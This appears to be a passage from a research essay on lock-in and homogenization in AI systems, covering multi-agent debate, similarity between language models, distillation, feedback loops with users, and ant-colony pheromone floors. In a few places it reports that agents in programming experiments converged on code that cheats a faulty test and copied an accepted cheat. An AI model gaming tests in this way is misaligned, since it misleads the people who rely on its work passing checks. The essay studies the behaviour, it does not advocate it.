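In a typical debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain assumptions, debate leaves an agent's expected belief in the correct answer unchanged, so sharing reasons as well as choices may not prevent cascades.

In this model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent counts how many of the agents it listened to, including itself, gave each answer, and adds that count to the answer's weight. This is Pólya's urn with several balls added at once.

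Suppose five identical agents each have a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one. Each is right with a probability of 60 percent, so on average three answers are right and two are wrong. Adding these to the weights gives 6 and 4, which is still 60 percent. If four agents happen to be right, the weights become 7 and 3, and if only two are, they become 5 and 5. In general, if an agent has total weight S and belief p, and listens to n agents with the same belief on average, its expected new belief is

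(Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. A particular debate can move toward the truth or away from it, but these movements balance out on average, as gains and losses in popularity do for a neutral choice under random drift.

Voting is different because it combines independent answers. Before the debate, a majority of the five agents is right 68 percent of the time. After one round of debate, the calculated figure is 67 percent, because all five agents have reacted to the same lucky or unlucky answers.

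The theorem requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it listens to. This condition holds if all the agents are identical and see every answer, but it can fail if each sees only its neighbors in a line or a ring. An agent that listens to better-informed agents can improve on average. The model also assumes that agents count answers without judging them, so a good argument has no more influence than a bad one.

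Choi and colleagues tested debate on seven sets of questions with five agents. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | One agent | Best form of debate | Majority vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 70% | 72% |

Individual agents' accuracy stayed roughly level between rounds on most tasks, as the theorem predicts. But on formal logic, the Qwen agents fell from 49 percent in the first round to 40 percent in the fifth, so debate can also reduce accuracy. Agents often found the right answer and then abandoned it. When the researchers artificially made them keep any correct answer they had given, accuracy on the same task after five rounds was 68 percent, compared with 50 percent in ordinary debate.

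Debate can beat voting if a minority has the right answer and the others recognize it, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Debate Helps*. The gain from debate is the number of wrong majority answers it corrects minus the number of correct ones it spoils. Debate barely improved on voting with Qwen2.5-3B, but it brought a lasting improvement with the newer Qwen3-4B. With the same computing budget, debate among Qwen3-4B agents averaged 74.8 percent accuracy across eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6 percent for a vote among 20 independent answers. Most of this difference came from 60 questions on morality, where accuracy rose from 30 to 50 percent. Without them, the gain was less than one percentage point.

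Zhao and colleagues also kept the proposed answers the same and changed only the evidence for them. Correct evidence made agents more likely to choose the right answer, which contradicts the assumption that agents merely count answers. Theorists have also described conditions under which debate favors the right answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected belief in the right answer rises if agents report their confidence and it tends to be higher when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proves the same for agents trained to criticize the answers they read, if their criticism favors the truth. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that debate can beat voting under other conditions.

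These results are compatible with the theorem by Choi and colleagues, because each was obtained without one of its assumptions. It is less clear how often the gains occur in practice. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies of multi-agent systems, many of which had compared a group with a single answer from one model. Groups won 123 comparisons, but 53 of those advantages disappeared when the single model could also produce several answers. Groups were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines with repeated samples or a matched budget.

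Another theorem in *PACE* shows that messages cannot add information about the answer if all agents start with the same evidence. Messages may still help agents use that evidence better, but so can extra thinking by one agent. Communication can help more when agents hold different evidence, as in the repair example, but only if they share and understand it. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments with divided evidence, debate did worse than random guessing among the four options.

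### Which groups missed something better?

The only goal of the naming game was to agree, much as drivers benefit from all using the same side of the road. In the other experiments, agreement could have drawbacks.

| Experiment | What the agents converged on | Was there a better option? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming game | One letter | No, every letter worked equally well |
| Bitcoin forecasts | Nearly identical sentences | No known right answer, but the first answers were more varied |
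| Song recommendations | Early favorites | Yes, by the agents' own independent judgment |
| Programming | Code that cheats the test | Yes, reporting the faulty test |
| Debate | One answer, in some cases | Yes, when agents abandoned a correct answer |

The song and programming experiments show the most harm, but neither proves permanent lock-in. Hashemi and colleagues followed 720 agents per group, and the groups might have corrected themselves in a longer run. In Vaid's networks, most agents were still honest after three rounds of spreading, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

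Without retraining, the lock-in is in the record, not the model, so it can disappear when agents stop reading the record. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents solved a second problem in the same conversation but with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Clearing a record is much easier than retraining a model, but it also deletes any useful work the agents had shared. Clearing the record would not be enough if a later model had already been trained on it, and Vaid leaves open whether a copied cheat would then cause lasting misbehavior.

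## Are today's models alike because they learned from each other?

Today's models are probably alike in part because they learned from each other, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the similarity this explains. In at least one simple test, the models give far more similar answers than people do. However, they also share human training data and training methods, and some of their common preferences appear before the stage at which developers usually train a model on another model's answers.

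### How alike are they?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and analyzed 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity in meaning of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the closest match. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same motto word for word.

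That reference point makes the effect look larger than it is, because any two relevant answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter baseline. Using answers from 43 of the original models, it compares answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. In the original study, about 61 percent of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some repetition therefore remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

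Jiang and colleagues described the time metaphors as two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues labeled the ideas directly, rivers appeared in 90 percent of the answers and weaving in 3 percent. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

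*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for single words, which avoids having to measure similarity between texts. The study put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, usually eight times each. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of all answers. When asked to pick any word at all, the models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with those from a study of American undergraduates around 2004. The most common answer made up an average of 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the students', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories.

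| Category | Answer | Share of models' answers | Share of people's first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Oak | 95% | 31% |
| Fruit | Orange | 0.4% | 14% |
| Occupation | Doctor | 32% | 33% |
| Country | United States | 0.2% | 66% |

The students were a narrow group, and they listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave only one. Still, the gap is large, and repeated answers from the same model don't explain it. When Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer in the 14 categories with full human data, the leading answer's share was 75 percent among models and 34 percent among people.

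Parikh also tested whether the models were just picking common words. If they had chosen among the observed answers in proportion to each word's frequency in general text, the leading answer would have averaged 12 percent rather than 63 percent. This is strong evidence that the models' short answers are similar, but it doesn't show how similar their essays or plans are.

### Four explanations

Oak is a good answer, and the census shows only that the models' answers fall within a narrow range. It doesn't show whether they narrowed because the models learned from each other. At least four processes could have made the models alike, and more than one may have contributed.

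| Explanation | Do models learn from other models? | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping human training data | No | Models share preferences even if they have never seen AI text |
| Similar post-training | No | Models become more alike as developers turn them into assistants, even with human-written examples |
| Distillation | Yes | A student model moves toward its own teacher more than toward other models |
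| AI text on the web | Yes | Models become more alike as AI text replaces human text in their web data |

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it usually starts with fine-tuning on examples of good answers. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

### Preferences in the base model

If base models already have strong preferences, post-training can't be the only cause. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested whether they do, using metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics. The training metaphors taught the model a format without suggesting what to compare the five topics to. The model still favored a particular comparison for each of four topics.

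The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples. When this was the model's most common metaphor, it appeared in 48 to 92 percent of new answers, compared with only 1 to 12 percent when it was the sixth most common. Adding a single food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and the model kept writing about rivers.

Base models showed similar preferences without any fine-tuning. Llama gave varied answers when asked only to complete a metaphor about time, but when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87 percent of its answers compared time to a river. With the same prompt, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85 and 76 percent of their answers. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

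These results show that a model doesn't need to copy another model's answers during fine-tuning to develop a narrow preference. But they don't rule out copying during pretraining. The three base models date from 2024 and 2025, so their web data could already have included chatbots' writing, and Fortier and colleagues didn't examine that data. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to settle on its favorites. The researchers suggest it may have seen more text resembling an assistant's answers during pretraining.

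The results don't rule out that fine-tuning can introduce a preference. In a training set of about a thousand examples, five to seven copies of a food metaphor about time were enough to teach a model that metaphor. Commercial training sets are far larger and could contain another model's habit many times. The fine-tuning experiments also used only one base model, and Claude wrote the added metaphors, so the test wasn't free of another model's influence. The prompt-only experiments avoid that influence.

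### What post-training adds

Parikh traced the same process in OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The base model gave the most common answer among the 105 models 23 percent of the time. This rose to 54 percent after fine-tuning on example answers, and only to 57 percent after later stages.

Part of the jump comes from learning to answer questions at all. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities the model gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base model already gave the most common answer the highest probability in 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. Fine-tuning did not change that figure, which supports Fortier and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing preferences.

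"Serendipity" seems to be an exception. The OLMo base model never produced it in 199 attempts, but the fine-tuned version produced it 14 percent of the time. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of these contain an imaginary random-word tool, written by a model, that returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. One model may have passed the habit to another this way, but the evidence is only a correlation. Later training reduced the word's share to 2 percent, so the habit is much weaker in the final model than in the others.

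Two DeepSeek models descended from the same base model show how much later training can matter. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. Both had learned from model-written reasoning at some point in their development, so training on other models' outputs doesn't always lead to uniform answers, and other choices by the developer can have a larger effect.

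Reward models, which score answers during post-training, could make AI models alike even if they were never trained on each other's text. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer they studied and found that reward models agreed less well with people when several answers were about equally good. A model trained on those scores could learn to favor one good answer for no good reason, and models trained with similar reward models could learn the same favorite. In OLMo, though, the stages that use preferences and rewards changed little.

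### Students and teachers

Distillation makes a student model more like its teacher. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, compared how agents use software tools in customer service tasks. Part of their measure counts only optional steps, because any successful agent must take the required ones. For example, every agent has to call the cancellation tool to cancel a flight, but only some look up the booking details first.

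In a controlled experiment, a student model's tool use became more like its teacher's and less like that of another model that hadn't taught it. By simpler measures, the student became more similar to both, presumably because it was also becoming more competent. The change in tool use is the best evidence here that learning from a particular model causes similarity, since general improvement alone would not have made the student less like the second model.

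Evidence about commercial models is weaker because outsiders rarely know what those models were trained on. Yang and colleagues compared 18 models from eight companies with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reasoning version of the Chinese model Kimi-K2 scored 82.7 percent on tool-use similarity, almost the same as Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 at 83.0 percent. The other companies' models scored between 71.5 and 80.3 percent. The result is consistent with distillation from Claude, but similar training tasks could also have produced it.

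Similarity alone can be a very poor guide to which model another model learned from, its "teacher". *Who Taught You That?* (2025) tried to identify teachers by comparing their texts with their students' texts. Its average score was about 0.52, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. This makes it hard to interpret *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), which used similarity between responses as one of its two measures. It reported high degrees of distillation in most models it tested, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini among the exceptions. It also found more signs of distillation in base models than in finished assistants, which might reflect AI text on the web as much as deliberate copying.

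If several developers use the same teacher model, their models can become alike without learning from one another. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) trained 20 students on the same teacher's outputs and found almost no difference between them. But the students also started with identical parameters, so the experiment probably overstates how similar independently developed students would be.

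### Before and after AI text became common

If AI text on the web makes models alike, newer models should be more similar to each other than older ones were. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. For each period, it measured the distance between answers from different companies' models, where a smaller distance means more similar answers. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests from Jiang and colleagues, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

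The trend had the same direction whichever model represented each company, but its cause is unclear. Over the same period, developers changed their post-training and used more distillation. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't separate the effects of distillation, shared data and common training techniques. Similar formatting might also account for some of the trend. When Parikh tried a comparable measure on longer answers, one model stood out mainly because of the length and layout of its answers, though its one-word answers were ordinary.

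Once models are compared with others of similar size, the census shows no general trend toward the common answers. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved closer to those answers, but several recent Claude models moved away. AI text became more common on the web for all of these developers, so any effect it had was weak enough for other training choices to outweigh.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained mostly on text from before chatbots were widespread, gave the most common answer 60 percent of the time in the census. The much newer GPT-6.1 Sol did so 70 percent of the time. GPT-3.5's high rate could mean that most of the agreement is older than AI text on the web, or that later models agree with GPT-3.5 partly because they learned from it. Early ChatGPT models were an obvious source for others to copy, so comparing release dates cannot distinguish these possibilities.

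### Feedback through people

Models can also influence each other through human writers. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes research that found a sharp rise in words such as "delve" and "crucial" in biomedical abstracts after chatbots became available. Some authors probably pasted in a chatbot's text. Others may have picked up its vocabulary, and their own writing could then pass it on to later models even if developers removed AI-written pages from the training data.

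*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of feedback between one AI adviser and its users, in which everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every user takes a new measurement, reports a current estimate to the adviser and hears the adviser's combined estimate. Users treat the combined estimate as independent evidence, although it includes what they reported earlier, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

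The outcome depends on

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how much weight the adviser gives each user's estimate, and λ₂ is how much weight users give the adviser's. Qiu and colleagues proved that if the product is at most 1, the estimates converge to the truth. If it is above 1, they settle on a wrong value with probability 1. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are just over 0.1.

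Each trip to the adviser and back takes two rounds and multiplies the weight of old evidence by the product. If the product is 1.1, a measurement taken 100 rounds after the first one eventually counts for less than a hundredth as much. Early luck then has a lasting influence, as it did when the first few ants crossed one of two equal bridges.

However, "wrong" in this theorem means only that the estimate isn't exactly right. With 100 users and a product of 1.1, the final estimate can be calculated to be about as accurate as an average of 4,200 independent measurements. The more serious problem is that the group becomes ever more confident and gives later evidence too little weight. It could not correct an error that all the early measurements shared, or adapt if the true value changed.

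Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents that held opinions on four topics from an online debating forum. The agents repeatedly consulted an adviser that had read all their opinions, and had instructions on how much to trust it. On every topic, the agents' views became much more alike and moved toward one end of the scale. GPT-4.1 Nano played both the agents and the adviser, so the model's own biases could explain some of this. The agents also received no new evidence from outside the loop.

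For evidence from real users, the researchers analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

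Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A sudden change at an update makes slow social trends a less likely explanation, but a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides learning from more recent human data. It might be better at some tasks, for instance, and so attract different questions. The variety of people's messages also isn't the same as the variety of their beliefs, and Qiu and colleagues didn't test whether different companies' models became more alike. They propose randomized experiments, such as a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for some users.

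### A comparison that would separate the explanations

None of these studies varies the four possible causes one at a time. A suitable experiment would train several groups of small models from scratch on web text from before 2022, when hardly any of it came from language models. The models within each group would start with different human text and different human-written examples for fine-tuning. The experimenters would then make one change per group.

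| Group | Change | Compare with | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | – | Baseline |
| B | All models share a quarter of their pretraining text, written by people | A | Overlapping human data |
| C | As in B, but language models wrote the shared quarter, on the same topics | B | AI text on the web |
| D | All models share fine-tuning answers written by people | A | Similar post-training |
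| E | As in D, but one teacher model wrote the shared answers | D | Distillation |

C should be compared with B rather than A because any shared text can make models more alike, whoever wrote it. E should be compared with D for the same reason. Each group would need several repeats to show how much similarity varies by chance. The one-word requests from the census would be a simple test, and longer tasks would let people judge whether the lost answers were any good.

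Parikh proposes a cheaper test: fine-tuning an open base model with and without the model-written examples that contain "serendipity". This could show whether one habit spreads through fine-tuning data, but measuring the effect of AI text from the web would still require controlling the pretraining data.

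## Does keeping a minimum share for rare outputs prevent lock-in?

A minimum share, or floor, prevents permanent lock-in because no option ever disappears. But a system can still keep a poor solution for longer than anyone could wait. Real data pull frequencies back toward those in human text, which a floor doesn't do. A little real data is enough to stop drift, but stopping amplification takes much more. The pull toward human text also holds back improvements.

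### How MAX–MIN Ant System sets its floor

In Stützle and Hoos's MAX–MIN Ant System, only one ant deposits pheromone in each round, usually the one with that round's best tour. To limit the extra amplification this causes, the algorithm keeps the pheromone on every road between a lower limit, τmin, and an upper limit, τmax. If an update pushes a value past either limit, the algorithm resets it to that limit.

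The upper limit, τmax, is based on the level at which evaporation stops a road's pheromone from rising. If a road is on the best tour in every round, its pheromone increases by 1/L per round, where L is the length of the tour, and a fraction ρ of it evaporates. The gain and loss are equal when the level reaches 1/(ρL). The algorithm sets τmax to this value, using the length of the best tour found so far as L.

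To set the lower limit, Stützle and Hoos start from how often an ant should rebuild the best tour once the search has converged. By "converged" they mean that one road at each choice has pheromone τmax and all the others have τmin. If an ant should rebuild the tour with probability P, and a tour of n towns consists of n equally difficult choices, the ant has to take the favored road each time with probability

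d = P^(1/n)

An ant has about n/2 towns to choose from on average, one favored and n/2 − 1 not. With α = 1 and no preference for short roads, it takes the favored road with probability τmax / (τmax + (n/2 − 1)τmin). Setting this equal to d gives

τmin = τmax × (1 − d) / ((n/2 − 1) × d)

For 100 towns and P = 0.05, d is 0.05^(1/100), or about 0.9705. The lower limit is then 0.0295 / (49 × 0.9705) of the upper limit, or about 1/1,600. Even with this low limit, an ant in a converged colony leaves the favored road about three times per tour, and 95 percent of tours differ from the best one, so the colony does not stagnate.

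The formula fails if ants respond more than proportionally to pheromone, which happens when the exponent α is above 1. Matthews (2008) found in *Improved Lower Limits for Pheromone Trails in Ant Colony Optimization* that stagnation still occurs with the recommended limits in that case. In the 100-town example, α = 2 turns the ratio of 1/1,600 into about 1 in 2.6 million, and an ant would repeat the best tour a calculated 99.8 percent of the time. Bringing that back to 5 percent would require a floor of about 1/40 of the upper limit. A low sampling temperature weakens a floor in a language model in the same way. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that has learned a probability of 1 percent for one of two answers gives that answer only 0.01 percent of the time.

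### What happened when the floor was removed

Stützle and Hoos ran their algorithm with and without the floor on four standard traveling salesman problems, leaving everything else the same. They also tried a more aggressive version, in which the best tour found so far received the pheromone in every round. The table shows how much longer the resulting tours were than the shortest possible tour, averaged over 25 runs.

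| Problem | Towns | Best of the round, with floor | Best of the round, no floor | Best so far, with floor | Best so far, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eil51 | 51 | 0.43% | 0.43% | 0.75% | 1.89% |
| kroA100 | 100 | 0.26% | 0.43% | 0.64% | 2.50% |
| d198 | 198 | 1.09% | 1.70% | 2.26% | 4.40% |
| lin318 | 318 | 0.75% | 1.43% | 2.08% | 6.02% |

In the standard version, the floor made no difference on the smallest problem and cut the excess length by a third to a half on the other three. It helped more in the aggressive version, where premature convergence was a bigger danger. But on all four problems, the aggressive version with a floor did worse than the standard version without one, so reducing amplification helped more than adding a floor.

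The exact height of the floor mattered less than having one. When Stützle and Hoos varied P from 0.0005 to 0.5 on d198, the average excess stayed between 1.09 and 1.55 percent, always lower than with no floor.

Some runs got stuck even with a floor. In later experiments, Stützle and Hoos added a step that improves each tour by swapping a few roads. On two problems where the distance between towns depends on the direction of travel, the algorithm found the best tour in every run only when they also reset the pheromone occasionally. They suggest that some mediocre tours attract the search from a large region, and that escaping them requires changing much of the tour at once.

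### A guarantee without a deadline

Stützle and Dorigo (2002), in *A short convergence proof for a class of ant colony optimization algorithms*, proved that the probability of finding a best solution at least once approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. Carvelli and Sebastiani, in *Some Issues of ACO Algorithm Convergence*, set out an argument for algorithms with fixed pheromone limits that takes only a few steps. If an ant never has more than D options, even the least favored one has a probability of at least

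m = τmin^α / ((D − 1)τmax^α + τmin^α)

Building a best solution takes at most some number of choices, K. Whatever earlier ants have done, the next ant therefore builds it with a probability of at least m^K. The probability that A ants all miss it in each of t rounds is at most

(1 − m^K)^(At)

and this shrinks to zero as t increases.

The proof doesn't require the ants to learn anything. Carvelli and Sebastiani note that random search, which picks every solution with equal probability and ignores earlier results, also finds a best solution eventually. But the theorem does rule out permanent lock-in, which a colony without a floor can't always avoid. *Convergence and Running Time of Time-dependent Ant Colony Algorithms* (Manthey, van Rhijn and colleagues, 2025) describes Walter Gutjahr's result for an ant algorithm with constant evaporation and no floor. The algorithm finds the best solution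 with probability 1 − ε, where ε depends on the settings, and running more rounds doesn't guarantee success.

With a fixed floor, the ants also never settle on the best solution, even after finding it. Gutjahr's remedy was a floor that falls very slowly, in proportion to 1/ln(t + 1), where t is the number of rounds. This floor halves between round 100 and about round 10,000, and halves again by about round 100 million.

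In the proof Carvelli and Sebastiani present, the chance of building a best solution in round t is at least a constant times 1/ln(t + 1)^(αK). Any fixed power of a logarithm eventually grows more slowly than t, so these chances add up to infinity over all rounds, and the ants find a best solution with probability 1. After that, only the roads on that solution receive pheromone. The minimum pheromone level on the other roads falls toward zero, and the probability that every ant builds the best solution approaches 1.

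Neither proof gives a useful time limit. Suppose a solution consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, and a colony has converged on one answer to each, with the other answer at a floor of 1/100. The probability of building the solution that differs in every choice is then (1/100)^100, or 10^−200, per try. A computer making a billion tries a second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10^27. The table gives the calculated average number of tries needed to build one particular better solution.

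| Floor | Samples that differ from the favored solution | Tries if one choice must change | Tries if two must change | Tries if all 100 must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 10% | 1,100 | 1.1 million | 10^300 |
| 1/100 | 63% | 270 | 27,000 | 10^200 |
| 1/20 | 99% | 3,200 | 61,000 | 10^130 |

The second column shows the drawback of the floor. With a floor of 1/100, a sample matches the favored solution in all 100 choices with probability 0.99^100, or 37 percent, so 63 percent of samples depart from it even if it is the best possible solution. This is acceptable in an ant colony algorithm because the program stores the best solution found and reports it at the end. A chatbot's samples, however, go directly to users. Its developer could apply a floor only when generating new candidates for training, and leave it out when the model answers questions.

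Raising the minimum share doesn't always speed up the search. If only one of 100 choices has to change, a minimum of 1/100 is fastest, because a higher one changes too many of the other 99, which were already right.

A minimum share is therefore most useful when small improvements lead step by step to a much better solution, as they often do in the traveling salesman problem. It would help much less on the randomly generated assignment problems described earlier, where knowing a good solution is almost no help in finding the best one.

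The way ants divide the work can matter as much as the floor. Manthey and colleagues studied how ants find the shortest route to one destination from each of n places, on maps of one-way roads. One ant starts from each place and updates the trail only on roads leading out of that place. With a falling floor and constant evaporation, the expected number of rounds needed to find all the shortest routes grows no faster than n⁴ ln n. An ant that starts near the destination finds its route easily, and ants farther away can then build on its trail.

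By contrast, Manthey and colleagues cite a map that Nattapat Attiratanasunthron and Jittat Fakcharoenphol constructed, on which MAX–MIN Ant System takes exponential time when all ants start from the same place. Ordinary route-finding programs solve the same problem quickly. Both ant algorithms keep a minimum share for rare choices, but only the first breaks the problem into steps that ants can learn one at a time.

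### Floors in language models

Most language models already give every possible text some chance of appearing, because their last step turns scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero. This is a weak guarantee, since the chance can be extremely small. If a good answer consists of 100 words or word pieces, and the model gives each a probability of 1 percent, the whole answer has a probability of 10^−200. Many sampling rules remove even that chance, for example by choosing only among the 50 most probable options at each step.

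A floor also doesn't preserve how common each option used to be. Suppose people use two equally good words 90 and 10 percent of the time, and a model that is only a frequency table learns from its own outputs, with a floor of 1 percent for each word. Both words stay in use, but drift can make either one the more common, and in the long run each is more common half of the time. Mixing in human text in every round pulls the frequencies back toward 90 and 10 percent, whichever word has become too common.

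As described earlier, human text also sets a floor for each word, but in proportion to how often people use it. Nonsense words that people never use therefore get no protection, whereas a uniform floor would protect them as much as any other word.

### How much variety real data preserve

The pull of real data makes it possible to calculate how much variety lasts. Suppose a share a of each round's training data is real, and a word has exactly its true frequency q in that part. The rest consists of μ outputs from the last model, which uses the word with probability p. If X of the outputs contain the word, its new probability is

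p′ = aq + (1 − a)X/μ

Let v be the average squared distance between p and q after many rounds. In each round, luck adds p(1 − p)/μ to the squared distance on average, and the real data then multiply the distance by 1 − a, and so its square by (1 − a)². Because the average of p is q, the average of p(1 − p) is q(1 − q) − v. When the process has settled, the two effects balance:

v = (1 − a)² × [v + (q(1 − q) − v)/μ]

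Solving for v gives the expected variety that remains, as a fraction of the variety in the real data:

[1 − (1 − a)²] / [1 − (1 − a)² + (1 − a)²/μ]

With μ = 100, a real share of 10 percent preserves 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.0081), or about 96 percent of the variety, and a real share of 1 percent preserves about 67 percent. The earlier figures of 95 and 66 percent were slightly lower because the human text in that calculation was a random sample. With the same number of outputs, an approximate calculation shows that a floor of 1 percent under two equally common words preserves a little under 40 percent.

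These figures cover only drift, so the next table adds two other cases, calculated for unlimited outputs. In the first, a model samples at a temperature of 0.8, and one of two equally good answers, each used by half of people, has gained a small lead. In the second, users pick between two captions at a time, as in the earlier example. The best caption makes up 10 percent of the human data and wins three out of four comparisons against any other.

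| Real share of training data | Variety preserved against drift (μ = 100) | Final share of the answer with the early lead | Final share of the best caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 67% | 99% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 88% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99% | 50% | 17% |

Making 10 percent of the data real is more than enough to counter drift but does little against amplification. At a temperature of 0.8, a small lead grows by a factor of 1.25 per round when all the data are generated. If a fraction *a* of the data is real, the factor is (1 − *a*) × 1.25, so the lead shrinks only when more than 20 percent of the data are real. Below that level, which answer leads still depends on chance, although the other answer never disappears.

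The last column shows the drawback of using real data. It holds back answers that become common because they are better, as well as those that become common by luck. If half the data are real, the best caption stays close to the 10 percent share it has in human writing. For tasks with checkable answers, this is a reason to rely more on a good verifier and less on real data. For open-ended tasks, the drawback may be worth accepting. A developer could also add newly discovered good answers to the reference data, but would need a way to recognize them.

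### What the stability theorems require

The 20 percent threshold is an example of a more general rule. If retraining on purely generated data multiplies a small shift in a model's outputs by g, mixing in real data reduces the factor to g times the generated share of the data. The shift dies out if this product is below 1. Researchers have proved versions of this rule, and related results, for more complicated models.

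*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data* (Quentin Bertrand and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model retrained on a mixture of real data and its own outputs stays close to a stable state if the first model is good enough and the share of real data is large enough. The theorem requires the ratio of synthetic to real data, multiplied by a number that grows with the first model's error, to be below one half. Even for a perfect first model, it applies only if there is more than twice as much real data as synthetic data.

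A condition like Bertrand's is stricter than necessary in simple cases. A frequency table at a temperature of 1 has g = 1, so any share of real data above zero makes a shift fade, even if slowly. A system that fails to meet the condition therefore won't necessarily collapse. The table compares the condition with later results covered in earlier sections.

| Theorem | What it requires | What it guarantees |
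|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and colleagues (2023) | A good first model and a large enough share of real data | Small errors in one model die out |
| Gao and Li (2025) | New captions that keep arriving from outside | Average caption variety stays above a fixed level |
| Wei and colleagues on networks (2026) | Feedback that shrinks around every loop between models | Small disturbances in the whole group die out |
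| Wei and colleagues on changing tastes (2026) | Enough outside data | The same end state from any starting point |

The last guarantee comes closest to preventing lock-in, because it means early luck can't determine the outcome. The first and third cover only small disturbances near a steady state, and a system could have several such states. Lock-in is a kind of stability, so a stability theorem isn't enough unless it also identifies which state the system will reach.

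A model can stop deteriorating and still be less accurate than it would have been with real data alone. According to Xie and Hu, even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause model collapse, and other researchers put the figure as low as 1 percent. These findings can be consistent with the theorems because "collapse" covers different things, including this stable loss of accuracy. Hodel and West's test with 10 percent real text also measured accuracy rather than the survival of rare outputs.

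### Paying a model to stay varied

Developers can also reward variety directly. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and a score determines which ones become more likely. An entropy bonus adds a second term to the score, b times the entropy of the model's answers. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. It is zero if the model always gives the same answer and highest if all answers are equally likely. If training works perfectly, a model with an entropy bonus gives an answer of reward r with a probability proportional to

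e^(r/b)

With an entropy bonus, no answer's probability reaches zero, and equally good answers get equal shares. The effect resembles a floor that is lower for worse answers. A related method penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from before reinforcement learning. Each answer's probability is then proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/b), where r is the answer's reward and b is the strength of the penalty, so equally good answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. This resembles the effect of adding real data, though the reference model may already produce a narrow range of answers.

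Increasing an entropy bonus can suddenly make a model much less accurate. Suppose a question has one right answer with a reward of 1 and 1,000 wrong answers with a reward of 0. With b = 0.1, the right answer has a weight of e^10, or about 22,000, against a total of 1,000 for the wrong ones, so the model is right 96 percent of the time. With b = 0.2, the right answer's weight is only e^5, or about 148, and the model is right 13 percent of the time because the wrong answers together outweigh the right one, even though each is unlikely.

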